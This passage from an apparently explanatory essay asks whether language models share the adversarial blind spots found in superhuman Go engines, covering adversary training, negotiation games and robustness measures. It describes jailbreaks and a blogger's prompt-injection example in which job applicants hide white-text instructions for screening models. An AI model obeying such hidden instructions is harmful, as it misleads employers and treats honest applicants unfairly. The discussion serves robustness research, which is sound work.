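They would also need to vary the reply format. Piche and colleagues found that the format could affect a model's behaviour, but followed earlier advice to pick one that worked and keep to it.

### How hard researchers have looked

Researchers have trained few strong adversaries against language models, so undiscovered blind spots could easily exist. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model because their computing power was limited. When Piche and colleagues attacked their own Advantage Alignment agents, each training run took about 12 hours on one GPU. The adversary that learned to capture KataGo's rings of stones needed far more computation.

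The Go researchers also nearly missed that adversary. One of them recalls in the online discussion that the team considered cancelling its training because it seemed unable to beat the patched KataGo. They let it continue because they had idle GPUs, and a few days later it began to win. If they had stopped a week earlier, their failure to find a winning adversary would have looked like evidence that KataGo was safe.

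Longer searches might still miss blind spots in language models if the adversary can exploit easier weaknesses instead. In Go, the researchers found the weakness with rings only after blocking the passing trick, and it took over 100 times as much computation to find. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo's weaknesses to be hard to find because self-play usually removes the easy ones. General-purpose language models haven't been trained as intensively on these games, so an adversary may be able to profit from their predictable moves or generous offers without finding anything subtler.

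A better search would first fix the known weaknesses. Researchers could give the target a random-number tool and the correct probabilities in matching pennies, or train it to reciprocate in a social dilemma. If a new adversary still won, they could check whether it had exploited a rare mistake or another general one. Piche and colleagues followed this plan on a small scale when they attacked their reciprocating agents.

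### Whether the target must be superhuman

Language models are far from superhuman in most of these games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* reports that they make mistakes even in tic-tac-toe and Nim, a simple game of taking objects from piles. Li and colleagues tested models at poker, and every one lost, even with expert advice. When such a player loses to an adversary, the obvious explanation is general weakness.

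Research on adversaries faced the same problem before the Go experiments. In 2020, Gleave and others trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots that performed below human level. As Tseng and colleagues explain, the robots may have lost because of their limited ability. The attack on KataGo was a way to test that explanation. Most experiments with language models still don't establish whether the models lose for the same reason.

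However, a model can have a blind spot in one part of a game without being superhuman, or even good, at the whole game. If GPT-OSS-120B always ranked the three hands correctly except when an opponent misstated the rule, it would have a specific failure in an otherwise reliable skill. The right test would be to compare its answers with and without the false claim, rather than measure its bargaining against a champion's.

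Tseng and colleagues propose three measures for both Go engines and general agents: whether a human would avoid the blunder, how much computation an attacker needs for training, and how efficiently the target can overcome a weakness by computing more during play. GPT-OSS-120B does badly on the first two in Trust-and-Split, at least at low effort, and the third is untested. But a player that blundered constantly would also do badly on these measures, so identifying a blind spot also requires a separate test of ordinary play.

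### More moves than a board allows

A Go player has at most 362 choices in a turn: 361 points on the board and a pass. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but a negotiator still has far more ways to influence its opponent than a Go player does. Tseng and colleagues give Go's limited choice of moves as one reason it should be easier to defend than other settings.

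The same variety makes weaknesses harder to find. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) argues that open-ended language complicates learning because every utterance is a possible action, and that a learner may stall if its opponents are too strong or too weak. Its trained agent had an average win rate of 54.76% against GPT-4 across six games, but the aim was to train a better player, not to find GPT-4's particular weaknesses.

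Garcia Segura and colleagues only let players choose between two moves. They write that conversation might strengthen or weaken an opponent's ability to shape a learner, or change the results in some other way. Language could help both sides, since an adversary could use it to signal its intentions or negotiate before a move, and the target could use it to ask questions or propose conditions.

Free text also makes it harder to decide whether a situation is rare. Almost every long message is new, so a model that makes a mistake after one particular sentence doesn't necessarily have a blind spot. Researchers have to define the kind of message that causes the mistake. GPT-OSS-120B's failure may be rare if it accepts false statements only about the rules, but if it accepts any confident claim about the game, the false rule is one example of general credulity.

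### What Go researchers say about language models

Several people have used the Go results to predict how vulnerable other AI systems will be. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than humans, whereas language models were still below human level at many tasks, and it had trained for direct competition. They argue that a successful attack on KataGo suggests many other systems are vulnerable too. But they acknowledge that Go engines could be unusually vulnerable, and recommend testing strong systems in other games.

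Tseng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the failure of their defences, and expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications than in Go. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (July 2024), Adam Gleave, who worked on both projects, said that if researchers couldn't solve the problem in Go, there was little prospect of soon fixing similar problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. In the same article, KataGo's creator, David Wu, described strong Go engines as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

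These arguments give a good reason to expect weaknesses in language models, but little reason to expect one kind over another. A model that always overpays is vulnerable without having a blind spot. Jailbreaks are closer to blind spots, because a chatbot that normally refuses a request may comply when someone words it differently. But a jailbreak gets around a restriction on what the model will do, and doesn't necessarily show that the model has misjudged a game.

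In *I Am Going To Hit AI With A Hammer*, the blogger kingcnut extends the comparison to language models that make decisions, such as which job applicants to interview. Applicants can hide instructions in white text that the model reads but a person doesn't see. Because many organisations use the same few models, attackers can learn how these models respond before applying. This is a plausible way to exploit a model, but a hidden instruction can work without the model misjudging who the best candidate is. A closer parallel to KataGo would be an application with no hidden text that led the model to rate an obviously unsuitable person highly.

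Other people think the Go result may not generalise. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one commenter called it a curiosity because it seemed to exploit a solvable weakness in one type of neural network. Another replied that people would keep finding such failures if they had enough reason to look, and asked sceptics to predict which systems would be free of them. Tseng and colleagues' later experiment counts against the first commenter's explanation, since their transformer engine also lost to rings. The transformer design, which most language models share, therefore doesn't prevent blind spots.

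How the engines learned may matter more, since Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes their blind spots. Language models learn first from human writing, which includes many accounts of lies and bad bargains, so they may not develop the same blind spots. Heavy self-play training afterwards could create similar ones, and developers would then need new adversaries to find them.
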